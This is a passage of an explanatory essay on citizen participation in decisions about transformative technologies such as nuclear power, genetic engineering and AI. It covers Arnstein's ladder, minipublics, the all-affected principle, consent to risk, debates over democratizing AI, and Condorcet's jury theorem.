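# Democratic participation in decisions about transformative technology and why citizens should be involved

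## What counts as citizen participation in decisions about technology?

Citizen participation means that members of the public take part in a particular public decision, beyond voting in general elections. A farmer who writes to a regulator about a new pesticide is participating, as are the members of a panel that a parliament convenes to study genetic engineering and the voters in a town referendum on a nuclear waste store. Disputes about participation are sharpest when the decision concerns a transformative technology, meaning one that changes the lives of very many people, including people who did not choose to use it.

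Nuclear power is the standard example of a technology that affects people who don't buy it. A household can buy all its electricity from a wind farm and still live a few miles from a reactor, and the reactor's waste will outlast all the plant's customers. Pollen from a genetically engineered crop can drift onto the land of a farmer who planted something else. Employers use AI systems to sort job applications, including those from people who have never used a chatbot.

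Consumers can protect themselves from a product by buying something else, but this does little about its wider effects. General elections also give citizens little control over technology. Voters pick one party every few years for its positions on taxes, schools, defence and much else, and few people choose a party for its position on the design of a reactor. After the election, the detailed choices pass to agencies, companies and the experts who advise them. In *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* (1989), Fiorino, an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, called the result a participatory dilemma, because Americans expect to influence decisions about risk but their institutions give them little means of doing so. He added that the usual remedies for complexity, such as a career civil service and quantitative models of risk, deepen the problem by putting more specialists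 between the citizen and the decision. Some democratic theorists go further and argue that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it (the all-affected principle), but one can accept Fiorino's diagnosis without accepting that principle.

The National Research Council's *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making*, a study for several US agencies, defines participation as organised processes by which governments and private organisations engage the public in assessing, planning and deciding. Including private organisations matters because companies make many of the decisions about technology. A street protest or a lawsuit may change a decision, but it does not count as participation in this sense because it acts from outside the decision-making process. AI simulations that stand in for the public do not count either. *Deliberative Approaches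 to Inclusive Governance* (2025), by Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues, includes a warning that even if simulated citizens arrive at a good policy, no actual citizen has had any part in it.

### The forms, from least power to most

Written comments and public hearings give the public the least influence. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 made them routine. A federal agency announces a proposed rule, anyone may comment, and the agency then decides. People choose whether to take part, which favours those with time, money and the backing of an organisation. When North Carolina drew up its water-pollution plans in the 1970s, it used seventeen methods to involve the public, from newsletters and slide shows to "goal-setting workshops". Fiorino reports that more than half of those who took part represented an organised interest group.

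Consultation, which includes hearings, means asking the public for views that the decision-maker is free to disregard. In a survey or an invited meeting, the organiser chooses whom to ask, which can give a fairer cross-section than an open hearing. But the organiser also chooses what to ask, which can undo that advantage. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) described survey after survey in poor American neighbourhoods in which mothers asked above all for small playgrounds. Most answered without knowing what else was possible. Arnstein argued that they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was an option.

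Minipublics try to repair both defects, the skewed attendance and the uninformed answer. A minipublic is a small group of citizens who learn about an issue, discuss it and give a judgment. Organisers usually choose the members by lottery, a method called sortition, and it normally has two stages. Invitations go first to a large random sample of households. Only a small share accept, and the volunteers tend to be better educated and more interested in politics than their neighbours, so the organisers hold a second lottery among them, with quotas for age, sex, region and education. The quotas correct for the traits they name. They do not correct for a willingness to give up several weekends. Four designs are common:

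| Form | Usual size | What the members do | What they produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' jury | 12 to 25 | Hear and question witnesses over a few days | A verdict or a set of recommendations |
| Consensus conference | 10 to 25 | Prepare over two weekends, then question experts in public for three or four days | A report that the panel writes itself |
| Deliberative poll | Often several hundred | Answer a questionnaire, discuss the issue for a weekend, answer it again | A record of how opinions changed, with no joint recommendation |
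| Citizens' assembly | 50 to 200 | Meet over several days or months | Recommendations, usually adopted by vote |

The body that convenes a minipublic nearly always makes the final decision, so a citizens' assembly formally has no more power than a survey. Its power in practice depends on what the convener promised. The Paris city council has promised more than most. It wrote a permanent citizens' assembly into its rules in 2021, and the assembly later drafted a bill on homelessness, which became law when the council passed it in July 2024. According to Barry and colleagues, assembly members, politicians and civil servants met three times to turn 43 ideas into 20 measures and settle the wording.

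On a shared decision board, citizens sit and vote alongside officials, company representatives or experts. They may be appointed, elected from neighbourhood groups or chosen by lottery, and the board decides whatever its mandate covers, such as the safety rules of a waste site. The number of seats citizens hold matters a good deal, because officials who dominate a board can outvote a few hand-picked residents, whereas a resident majority can run the programme.

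In a referendum, every registered voter may take part, and if the vote is binding, the majority decides. A veto is narrower because the community or its council can stop a project but cannot replace it with a different one. Both powers returned to the news in 2026 with votes on data centres. They are the strongest powers citizens can hold, but some advocates of participation distrust the referendum. The physicist Harvey Brooks, whose work Fiorino reviews, wanted lay people to immerse themselves in a technical issue and reason with experts while shielded from lobbyists. A referendum offers none of this, and Brooks preferred something between a jury and a citizens' commission.

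### Arnstein's ladder

Ranking these forms by power goes back to Arnstein, who had advised the US housing department on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal programme for poor urban districts. Her article equates citizen participation with citizen power and arranges it on eight rungs. She counts the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, as no participation because officials use them to "educate" or "cure" the participants. She calls the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism because people can hear and speak but the powerful still decide. Only the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give citizens real power over the result.

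Arnstein had experience with officials who presented the lower rungs of her ladder as the upper ones. At a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, residents demanded to know why nobody had involved them in drafting a proposal for federal money. The officials on the stage called the meeting itself an example of participation in planning, and to prove it they asked for a show of hands for and against a health clinic. An observer found this "a little like asking who favors motherhood". The ladder is still as useful for recognizing this kind of false participation as it was when Arnstein wrote.

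Arnstein's ladder is less useful as a yardstick, because it equates the quality of a process with how much power citizens have. One case in Arnstein's own article fits badly, because residents changed a plan through consultation, the fourth rung. Planners in Denver had assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents replied that the same shopkeepers gave credit, offered advice and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The programme dropped the lessons and set out to create new credit institutions.

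Dean (2017), in *Beyond radicalism and resignation*, argues that the ladder rests on one view of what participation is for. In one view, which Dean calls collective decision-making, citizens should share equally in power over the outcome, and anything less is not enough. In another, knowledge transfer, experts and elected leaders rightly decide, and the public supplies facts and values that these decision-makers lack. Someone who holds the second view will see a well-run consultation as complete participation. Dean also describes two other modes, "choice and voice" and "arbitration and oversight", and sorts all four by whether participants pursue their own interests or a common good, and by whether participants or organisers set the terms.

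The ladder is also harder to apply to decisions about technology. It divides people into two blocs, the powerful and the "have-nots". Arnstein conceded that neither bloc is really of one mind, but defended the simplification because each side does see the other that way. This may be adequate for a neighbourhood programme. But a reactor affects, among others, its neighbours, its workers, distant users of its electricity and generations not yet born, and "citizen control" leaves open which of them should be in control.

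The psychologists Gene Rowe and Lynn Frewer proposed a fuller test in 2000. Five of their criteria concern whether the public is likely to accept the procedure: the participants are representative, the organisers are independent, involvement comes early, it has a real influence on policy, and outsiders can see what is going on. Four concern whether the procedure is well run: participants have the information and time they need, the task is clear, the discussion is structured to help them reach a decision, and the cost is proportionate. These criteria can conflict. A binding referendum does very well on influence but poorly on structured discussion, while most citizens' assemblies do the reverse. A review by the US National Academies found that various formats had produced good and widely acceptable decisions, but that each had also failed at times and none was reliably the best.

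### Early or late

Of these criteria, early involvement is harder to meet than it sounds, for a reason the British scholar David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a society can still change it cheaply, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time the effects are plain, factories, laws, jobs and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Nobody in 1900 could have told a citizens' panel that cars would lead to suburbs and smog, and a panel that wanted to undo those effects today would need cities to be rebuilt.

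This dilemma means there is no single right moment for citizens to participate. A panel that meets early can still influence the main choices but has to rely on guesses, while one that meets late has facts but may find only minor details left to decide. Collingridge advised preferring technologies and decisions that a society can correct later, which suggests involving citizens repeatedly over the life of a technology. Douglas (2005), in *Inserting the Public into Science*, proposes another way to involve citizens early, which is to let them help direct the scientific studies that come before a decision. A regulator often has no legal right to share its final decision, but it can let citizens decide which problems the studies address and which kinds of error are most important to avoid.

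### From the 1960s to AI

The modern demand for participation entered United States law in 1964, when the Economic Opportunity Act called for "maximum feasible participation" by the communities that its anti-poverty programmes served. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 then required federal agencies to publish the environmental effects of major projects, and citizens could sue agencies that did not. About sixty percent of the participation provisions that Fiorino found in federal law date from the 1970s. After 1981, the Reagan administration cut funds for participation programmes, partly because it regarded them as a tool of environmental groups and partly because it preferred to base decisions on cost-benefit analysis. Energy shortages had already weakened support for participation, which many people blamed for delays to nuclear plants.

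Denmark was moving the other way. The Danish Board of Technology, which advised parliament, adapted the consensus conference, until then a meeting of medical experts, by putting lay people on the panel. It held the first in 1987, on gene technology, and other countries copied the design. Larger assemblies followed. British Columbia convened 160 citizens in 2004 to consider a new voting system, Ireland used an assembly before its 2018 referendum on abortion, and France asked 150 citizens in 2019 how to cut its carbon emissions. Public deliberation about AI is more recent, and companies run some of it. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has held a "Community Forum" using a deliberation platform built at Stanford University. In Canada, McGill University and two research institutes are preparing a public process on AI governance.

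### Three kinds of reason

Fiorino sorted the reasons for involving citizens into three kinds, which *How To Do Environmental Decision Making* (Webler and Tuler, 1998) restates. Normative reasons are about what is right, which in a democracy includes involving the people a decision affects. Substantive reasons are about the quality of the decision, because lay people, like the Denver residents, know things that scientists might miss. Instrumental reasons are about other goals that participation serves, such as avoiding lawsuits or winning trust and acceptance for a project.

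Webler and Tuler note that opponents have reasons of the same three kinds. Opponents may hold that only elected leaders have the right to decide, that lay people will misjudge the risks, or that participation takes too long. An "abundance movement" in the United States now makes the last objection, arguing that participatory procedures slow government down for too little benefit (Feinstein and Walters, 2026). Feinstein and Walters observe that both sides rely on assumptions about how much the public values these procedures, with little evidence.

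The instrumental, substantive and normative cases for participation need different evidence. The instrumental case is a prediction about behaviour, which researchers can test by comparing trust, acceptance, delay and litigation with and without participation. To test the substantive case, they have to examine whether new information or neglected values entered the decisions. The normative case rests on moral argument. Facts such as who took part and whether anything they said could have changed the result are also relevant, but a change in public support does not settle it.

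Participation can succeed by one standard and fail by another. Andy Stirling warns in *"Opening Up" and "Closing Down"* that participation can be used for justification just as much as expert analysis can. A ministry that has already chosen its reactor can hold a citizens' panel to make the choice look better, and the panel succeeds instrumentally if support rises. Arnstein put this kind of participation on the lowest rung of her ladder. Conversely, people who live near a reactor may be owed a say in it even if taking part leaves them all just as opposed to it.

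## Why should people affected by a technology have a say in it?

Writers on democracy and technology have offered four arguments that people affected by a technology are owed a say in it. The arguments are based on the effects of a decision, the risks it imposes, the way of life that a design fixes in place, and the equal standing of citizens. Some of them support giving people a share of power, while others support only a hearing, and advocates of participation often shift from one conclusion to the other.

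### The all-affected principle

Premise 1: Everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.

Premise 2: Decisions about a transformative technology affect many people who have no say in them.

Conclusion: Those people should get one.

Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the principle to a maxim in Justinian's code of Roman law, that what touches all alike must be approved by all. Its modern form comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who wrote in 1970 that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Dahl thought this was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he almost immediately raised problems with it. He asked whether people who pay more tax should have more say over taxes. He also recalled a friend in Latin America telling him, half seriously,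 that people there should vote in American elections because of what American politics does to their countries.

Some technologies can harm people who have no say in how they are used. Fung and Gray give an example from a Neal Stephenson novel, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the upper atmosphere to cool the earth. Some regions get a milder climate and others get worse storms. If Texans and their government are content, people in the regions with worse storms have no democratic way to object.

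The best-known attack on the principle that people should have a say in decisions that affect them is in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of the minimal state. In one of his examples, four men propose marriage to the same woman. Her choice will shape the lives of all four men, yet nobody would suggest that the five of them vote on it. In another, an orchestra's musicians depend on their conductor, Arturo Toscanini, to make money, but they have no right to a say in when he retires. Nozick argued that some ways of affecting people, such as cutting off an arm, violate their rights and are morally forbidden, while others are within the rights of the person who acts. He doubted that anything important was left for people to have a say in once decisions were sorted this way.

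The suitors example does refute the unqualified principle, because being affected, even deeply, is not enough to give someone a vote. In *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, Mark Warren narrows the principle to essential interests in self-development and self-determination. This helps less than one might hope, because whom people marry affects their self-development about as much as anything does.

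A better reply is that the marriage case works only because we already know whose decision it is. We do not know this about a reactor. If the neighbours have a strict right against every risk, however small, nobody may fly a plane over a house. Sobel's *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership* points out that rights this strict threaten everyone's liberty, as Nozick himself saw. But if the neighbours have no complaint until the reactor hurts them, its owner may put their lives at risk without owing them anything. The acceptable level of risk must lie somewhere in between, and a list of property rights does not settle where. Somebody has to set it, and that decision does not belong to the reactor's owner in the way that the decision to marry belongs to the bride. Nozick's sorting leaves decisions like this unassigned, and they make up a good deal of technology policy.

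### The boundary problem

Anyone applying the principle still has to decide who counts as affected. Democracy is rule by the people, but a vote cannot settle who the people are, because someone would first have to decide who may take part in it. Theorists call this the boundary problem. The all-affected principle attracted many of them because it seemed to solve the problem by defining the electorate as the people whom the decision affects.

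Whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, which makes it hard to say in advance who should have a vote. If a government must put a nuclear waste store beside one of two villages and picks the eastern one, life changes only there. So only the eastern villagers should have voted, but nobody could have known that until the vote was over, and both villages had a stake in it. The philosopher Robert Goodin concluded in 2007 that the principle must cover everyone whom a decision could possibly affect. This leaves no good way to limit who gets a vote, because the money for the store could have paid for a hospital in another province, or for malaria nets on another continent. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, quotes Goodin's conclusion that the ideal would be to give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything", no matter where they live.

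Goodin admitted that this is not feasible and called for the closest workable approximation. Lagerspetz replies that we have no way to measure how close an approximation is. Even if the whole world cannot vote on the waste store, the nation may not be the next best electorate, because the reasons against a world vote may also count against a national one. A million city dwellers who will never live near either site could outvote both villages. Goodin answered that people with nothing at stake would vote at random and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz finds this unrealistic because people often vote from trivial interests or old prejudices, and national disputes over nuclear waste probably support his view.

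One option is to give the villagers extra votes. Fung and Gray think influence in proportion to one's stake is the more natural reading of the principle, and Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, examine several ways to do it, including a rule that gives everyone the same total voting power to spread across decisions as they like. But the history of weighted voting is discouraging. Voters in Swedish and Finnish local elections once had between 1 and 100 votes, depending on the taxes they paid, and Lagerspetz observes that such systems were defended partly on the ground that public decisions affected the rich more. Weighting votes fairly would require people to agree beforehand on how much each of them stands to lose, which is usually what they are arguing about.

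Future people raise a separate problem. They may be most of those affected by nuclear waste or climate change, but they cannot vote or authorise anyone to vote for them. A parliament can appoint a guardian for their interests, which may well improve its decisions, but Lagerspetz denies that this is participation. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, argues that we cannot affect people who live several generations from now, so leaving them out does not exclude anyone who is affected. A familiar argument for this is that a big change in energy policy alters who meets whom and therefore who is born, so people living in 2500 could hardly complain that a different policy would have been better for them. But it is hard to believe that a leaking waste canister would not affect the people living above it.

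The rival all-subjected principle is much narrower, giving a claim to a say only to people whom a government can coerce. Lagerspetz's example is Olympe de Gouges, who argued during the French Revolution that if women could go to the scaffold, they could also sit in the legislature. The principle identifies the electorate before any vote takes place and fits the ordinary history of suffrage, but it is poorly suited to technology. For example, the Cattenom nuclear plant in France is about ten kilometres from Luxembourg. French law does not bind people in Luxembourg, so the principle gives them no claim to a say over the plant, even though an accident there could also affect them.

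The all-subjected principle also fails to keep the electorate as small as its supporters expect. Goodin notes in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that states claim the right to punish foreigners abroad for counterfeiting, piracy and terrorism, so their laws already bind the whole world in some matters. Song (2012) defends the state's borders on other grounds in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, arguing that democracy depends on equal rights, a real chance for each citizen to use them, and enough solidarity that citizens will listen to one another. States can secure these for a stable population, but an electorate that changed with every decision could not.

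Song's argument is persuasive about votes, but a vote is only one way to have a say. Lagerspetz criticizes the all-affected principle at length but keeps a weaker version, under which a person whose life a decision significantly affects has at least a presumptive right to be heard. Depending on the context, this may include a right to information, to consultation, to appeal, to sue, and sometimes to make the decision-maker reconsider. Luxembourgers could have all of these rights without a vote in France. Arnstein would have placed some of them on the middle rungs of her ladder, as tokenism, which seems too harsh for a right that a court will enforce. But the all-affected principle can't justify more than this right to be heard without other premises.

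### Consent to imposed risk

Premise 1: Nobody may expose other people to a serious risk without their consent.

Premise 2: Some technologies expose people to serious risks to which they have not consented.

Conclusion: Whoever wants to run such a technology must first obtain the consent of the people at risk.

This argument borrows from medicine, where a surgeon needs the patient's informed consent even for an operation that would certainly help. Kristin Shrader-Frechette, a philosopher of science who has written extensively about nuclear waste, asks why a company or ministry should need less than that from the people it endangers. She also points out that people with education, savings and other places to go are the best able to consent freely, and that they tend to refuse dangerous jobs and hazardous sites near their homes, while those who accept often do so because they have little choice.

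Requiring everyone's consent, as medicine does with each patient, would give every person affected by a technology a veto. A patient who refuses surgery doesn't stop others from having it, but a reactor can't be built for only some residents of a valley, so a single refusal would stop it for all of them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson made this objection in *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006). Suppose 10,000 people live near a site and each independently has a 99.9 percent chance of agreeing. The chance that all of them agree is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000, so even a very popular project would almost certainly fail. Each resident would also have a reason to hold out for a larger payment.

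A universal veto would not even protect people from risks they never accepted, because it favors risks that already exist over new ones. If a veto keeps a reactor out of the valley, the valley may burn coal instead, and nobody asked the people downwind of the coal plant for their consent either.

Hansson objects to giving up on consent and asking only whether the benefits outweigh the harms, because a large gain to strangers could then justify any danger to one person. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he starts from a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk by others, but allows an exposure if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. In road traffic, for example, my driving endangers you and yours endangers me, but we are both better off than if either could forbid the other to drive.

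Collective procedures serve as a substitute for consent. No individual can veto a reactor, but those at risk can take part in deciding which risks their community will accept, on what terms, and with what compensation. A neighbour who voted no has not consented, even if others call the decision "community consent". At best, she has a reason to put up with the result, because she had the same part in the decision as everyone else and gets a fair share of what the community gains.

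The substitute is therefore worth little when the group that regularly bears the risk is also regularly outvoted. Anna Stilz, a contributor to Fung and Gray's volume, gives the example of the Navajo, who can take part in every American election and still lack the numbers to defend their interests. Stilz concludes that inclusive procedures are too unreliable to protect what matters most to people. This is a good reason to set legal limits on what a majority may impose, but the people at risk should still be included, since limits cannot settle every case and someone will decide the rest. Pesch (2021), in *Imaginaries of Innovation*, complains that public debate treats technological risk as a lack of knowledge that better estimates can fix, when much of the problem is who may impose risks on whom and who is in a position to refuse.

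### Technology as legislation

Premise 1: Rules that fix how people live need a warrant from the people who live under them.

Premise 2: Some technical designs fix how people live about as firmly as laws do.

Conclusion: Those designs need a comparable warrant.

The political theorist Langdon Winner compared technical innovations to acts of legislation in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). One of his examples is a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed from the late 1940s. The machine was expensive and practical only on large farms. Winner reports that the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and that mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs by the end of the 1970s. He does not suggest that anyone plotted this. But a bill with the same effects would have gone through hearings,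 amendments and a vote in the state legislature, and farm workers could have attended the hearings.

Richard Sclove opens *Democracy and Technology* (1995) with the Spanish village of Ibieca, which got running water in the early 1970s. Families no longer had to fetch water from the fountain, and they eventually bought washing machines. The fountain and the public washbasin, where women had talked about the men while scrubbing laundry, were soon almost deserted. Running water had reorganised the village's social life. Sclove argues that technologies, like laws, are part of a society's structure, and that citizens should have the same kind of control over both.

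Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher of technology, argues that engineers' standards often contain political decisions that people have since forgotten. Boilers on American steamboats killed or injured thousands of people in the first half of the nineteenth century. Safer boilers were possible, but they cost more, and Congress did not impose effective rules until 1852. Engineers now take it for granted that a proper boiler has thick walls and a safety valve, but the public had to fight for decades to make that the standard.

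Defenders of free innovation object that products differ from laws because police don't force anyone to use them. No one would have arrested an Ibiecan who went on carrying water from the fountain. People adopt most technologies because they like them, and a market lets them try several designs at once and drop the bad ones, while a legislature usually picks one for everybody. Adam Thierer, in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), argues that innovators should be free to experiment by default and that governments should deal with harms as they appear. If every inventor needed public approval first, established firms would use the procedure to block newcomers. Nozick would add that the inventor has a right to the invention, and that people who come to depend on it gain no right to control it. His example is a bus that you lend to some neighbours for a year. The bus is still yours when you return,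 even if they have built their lives around it.

This objection is strong for most products but much weaker for the tomato harvester, because the growers chose it and the workers who lost their jobs were never its customers. Bargaining does not reliably fix this. Thomas Christiano, whose argument Fung and Gray summarise, points out that the party with more at stake in a bargain usually has less power in it, because it has more to lose by walking away. A labourer who needs work this week cannot negotiate over the design of next year's machines. The bus example does not help either, because the neighbours had an agreement with the owner from the start.

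Ibieca is a harder case for Sclove's argument. Every household had good reason to want running water, and it is hard to imagine a village meeting rejecting it. Nobody chose the deserted fountain, which resulted from many separate, sensible choices. A meeting might have accepted the pipes and kept a common washhouse, or it might have foreseen nothing, which is Collingridge's problem again. So the comparison with legislation supports public involvement in designs that many people will find hard to avoid and hard to undo, rather than public approval of every invention. The case is stronger when a public university did the work, as with the harvester.

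Pesch suggests where such involvement could have an effect. Developers promise that a technology is coming, the promise attracts money, and the money makes the promise come true. This process is a series of decisions by particular people, each with assumptions about how others ought to live, though from outside it looks like progress unfolding on its own. Pesch proposes that existing technology assessment bodies, which advise parliaments, bring those assumptions into public debate while the decisions are still open. He acknowledges that tracing an innovation back to individual developers is somewhat artificial. Such a debate gives nobody a veto, which avoids most of what Thierer fears but also means that a determined company could take part and change nothing.

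### Equality and unchecked power

Premise 1: People are not equals if some can set the conditions of other people's lives without having to answer to them.

Premise 2: The firms and experts who control a transformative technology can often do this.

Conclusion: The people who live under those conditions should share in control of the technology.

On this argument, even a benevolent company is a problem. Fung and Gray give the example of the Gates Foundation, which put about $100 million into AIDS treatment in Botswana. AIDS deaths fell significantly, but over the same period infant mortality rose and maternal mortality rose sharply. Some critics blame the programme's high salaries, which they think drew doctors and nurses away from primary care. The foundation meant well, but the people its priorities may have harmed had very little opportunity to influence them. Emma Saunders-Hastings and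 Rob Reich argue that these people would have been entitled to influence even if the programme had done no harm, because deciding what is good for other adults without asking them fails to respect them.

*A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) applies the argument to AI, drawing on the philosopher Iris Marion Young's view that people are dominated when others can determine the conditions of their actions and they have no such power in return. Search engines and social media feeds determine what millions of people read, and few people can easily do without them. Dutch municipalities have used software to detect welfare fraud, and civil servants often introduced it without a policy decision by elected politicians. Cheap access to a chatbot does nothing about this kind of power. New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI* argues that democracy concerns fair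 and equal collective decisions, which wide access to a product does not provide.

An obvious objection is that we already have a way to hold the powerful to account, because we elect governments that regulate companies. *Against “Democratizing AI”* (Himmelreich, 2022) develops this into a case against direct and broad participation in the governance of AI, with five objections. Himmelreich argues that AI raises no separate demand for legitimacy, because it always operates inside an institution, such as a police force or a bank, that already has the power in question and should already answer for it. New participatory bodies would then duplicate existing ones. He also argues that participation creates new injustice, because it takes time, money and connections that the worst-off people do not have. His last two objections are that participation is morally short-sighted and brings oversights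 of its own, and that it is the wrong sort of remedy for the injustices that lead people to call for it.

The objection that participation is redundant holds in some cases. If an elected government orders a welfare agency to use an algorithm after a proper debate, Wielinga and Buijsman agree that citizens have had an indirect part in the decision and that the system does not dominate them, though it may still oppress groups whose views nobody heard. But the Dutch civil servants had no such order. In the case of a search engine, the institution would not exist without the algorithm, so the algorithm is not just a tool that an older institution uses. Participation is not redundant where no elected body has made the decision.

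Elected governments have other limits too. *Democratising AI* (2023) counts legislation and regulatory agencies among the most practical means of public control because they require few new institutions, but warns that they get stuck in existing political quarrels and can affect only decisions made inside democratic countries. Delvenne and Parotte discuss deeper criticisms in *Technology assessment and democratic theories*. Benjamin Barber called representative government "thin" democracy because citizens who only choose rulers never learn to govern anything themselves. Noortje Marres holds that parliaments often fail to take up a problem in the form in which people meet it in daily life, so a public has to form around the issue somewhere else first. Marres's point is more useful here because it explains why protests over a technology so often start years before any party has a position on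 it, though it does not show that the public that forms should also make the decision.

On cost, *The urban right to AI* (2026) replies that cities already pay for consultation on roads and buildings, and that the expense should be compared with that of repairing a harmful system later. It would also leave technical settings to experts and give residents power over objectives and acceptable risks. These points do not fully answer Himmelreich's worry about who can afford to take part, which Wielinga and Buijsman propose to address by paying participants. They also see a danger in relying on marginalised people to explain their own exclusion repeatedly, and repeat a comparison with expecting wheelchair users to become architects so that someone will design accessible buildings. They accept that when people are too ill or too pressed to take part, officials must find another way to learn what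 those people need.

Himmelreich proposes making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, and much of the participation that Fiorino and Arnstein describe took place inside administration. He therefore disagrees with his critics less than his title suggests. His objection applies to an extra layer of committees for every AI product, but not to giving citizens a part in how a regulator sets its priorities or a city buys its software. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, are less conciliatory and treat eight common arguments against democratizing AI as misconceptions, though they grant that it may have real drawbacks.

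His scepticism is most useful against participation that companies run for themselves. *Power to the People* (2022) favours participation in AI development but sets a similar limit: a private exercise cannot replace democratic politics. People invited to a company's forum lack the rights they hold in a democracy, where decision-makers answer to them. Such a forum does not resolve the complaint that a firm has unchecked power, because the firm convenes it, designs it and may ignore it.

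### When the aim is acceptance

A developer who only wants planning permission would care little about these arguments, but may still favour participation as a way to calm the neighbours. The two motives are sometimes compatible, but they often conflict, and Andy Stirling's distinction between opening up and closing down a decision helps explain why. A participatory exercise closes a decision down when it produces a single recommendation that the authorities can cite, and opens it up when it sets out several defensible options and shows which values or assumptions favour each.

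A company that wants to build a waste store and needs local acceptance has good reason to consult residents only after it has chosen the site, ask them about landscaping and a community fund but not whether to build at all, and publish one agreed conclusion. If the residents are owed a say, nearly all of this is wrong. The company should consult them while other sites and methods are still possible, and a report that shows them still divided may accurately reflect what they think.

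Even philosophers can blur the difference between giving people a say because they are owed one and doing so to win their acceptance. Wielinga and Buijsman support their case partly with studies in which people judged a procedure fairer when they had a chance to speak and the decision-maker seemed to care. These studies measured how fair a procedure felt, and a skilled organiser can produce that feeling without giving up any power. The two motives conflict when an open process seems likely to harden opposition, perhaps because residents will learn about a risk they had not noticed. An organiser who wants acceptance then has a reason to narrow the process or call it off, even though residents who are owed a say are also owed a chance to discuss that risk.

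## Can citizens without technical training improve such decisions?

People can be owed a say in a decision and still decide badly. In *The Phantom Public* (1925), the American journalist Walter Lippmann compared the ordinary citizen to a deaf spectator in the back row, who ought to follow the play but can't quite stay awake. He did not think citizens were stupid, and admitted that even he, who watched public affairs for a living, lacked the time to form a worthwhile opinion on everything he was supposed to judge according to democratic theory.

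The economist Anthony Downs explained in 1957 why most people don't study policy questions closely. One vote among millions almost never changes a result, so a voter who spends a month studying reactor safety gets almost nothing for the effort. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that voters are also biased, which is worse than being ignorant. Random errors would cancel each other out, but Caplan found that the American public differed from economists in consistent directions, for example by underestimating the benefits of foreign trade. Holding a false belief about policy has no consequences for the individual voter, so people can keep whichever beliefs they find comforting.

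In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that a murder defendant should not have to accept a verdict from jurors who ignored the evidence. Voters also exercise power over other people, he says, and those people have the same right to a competent decision. He is willing to try systems that give more votes to people who know more. His argument is stronger when the decision is about technology. If a town votes that an unsafe dam is safe, a flood could also drown the people who voted the other way and the children who could not vote. Leaving the question of the dam's safety to engineers does not seem insulting to anyone.

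Part of this objection applies to elections but not to minipublics. A member of a panel of fifteen has a real chance of changing its conclusion, and the organisers give her time, witnesses and often a fee, so Downs's reason for staying ignorant mostly disappears. But a few weekends of briefings won't enable her to check the engineers' calculations. Those who defend participation as a way to get better decisions therefore have to explain how people who each know less than the experts could add anything. They often cite two mathematical results.

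### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the first result in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each member of a group has the same probability p of choosing correctly, independently of the others. If p is above one half, a majority vote is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows.

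Take three people who are each right with probability 0.55. All three are right with probability 0.55³, or about 0.166. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with probability 0.55² × 0.45, which adds about 0.408. The majority is therefore right about 57 percent of the time, slightly more often than one person alone. For 101 people, the same sum covers every way of getting at least 51 correct votes:

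P(majority right) = Σ C(101, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(101−k), for k from 51 to 101, ≈ 0.84

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 101. So 101 people who are each right only slightly more often than a coin toss would together outperform an expert who is right 80 percent of the time, and 1,001 such people would together be right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

The theorem also works in reverse. If each of the 101 is right with probability 0.45, the majority is right only about 16 percent of the time, and a larger group does even worse. Caplan's finding matters because a common prejudice could push most people's chance of being right below one half on some question about radiation or genes, and adding voters would then make the wrong answer nearly certain.

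Independence is at least as hard to satisfy as competence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot is not enough to secure it, because voters who never speak to one another may still rely on the same newspapers and witnesses. Suppose the evidence is good in three quarters of cases, and each person is then right with probability 0.65. In the remaining quarter the evidence is misleading, and each person is right with probability 0.25. The average is still 0.55, but a majority of 101 people is now right about 75 percent of the time. A majority of a hundred million would do no better, because the majority is almost always wrong when the evidence is misleading.

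The two conditions are also hard to meet together. Making votes independent requires holding fixed every influence the voters share, and in some of those fixed circumstances the voters will do worse than chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore rejects the conclusion that huge groups are infallible but defends the more modest claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable.

Experts share errors too. Engineers who learned from the same textbooks and use the same computer model may nearly always be right, but when the model is wrong they are all wrong, and hiring another engineer will not help much. Someone who makes different mistakes might help more, even if she is wrong more often.

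### Does diversity beat ability?

The second result comes from Hong and Page (2004), who tried to make this idea precise. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, they reported that a team picked at random from a pool of capable problem solvers could beat a team of the best individual performers. Scott Page's intuition, given in the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, is that the best problem solvers tend to approach a problem in similar ways, so putting them together adds little.

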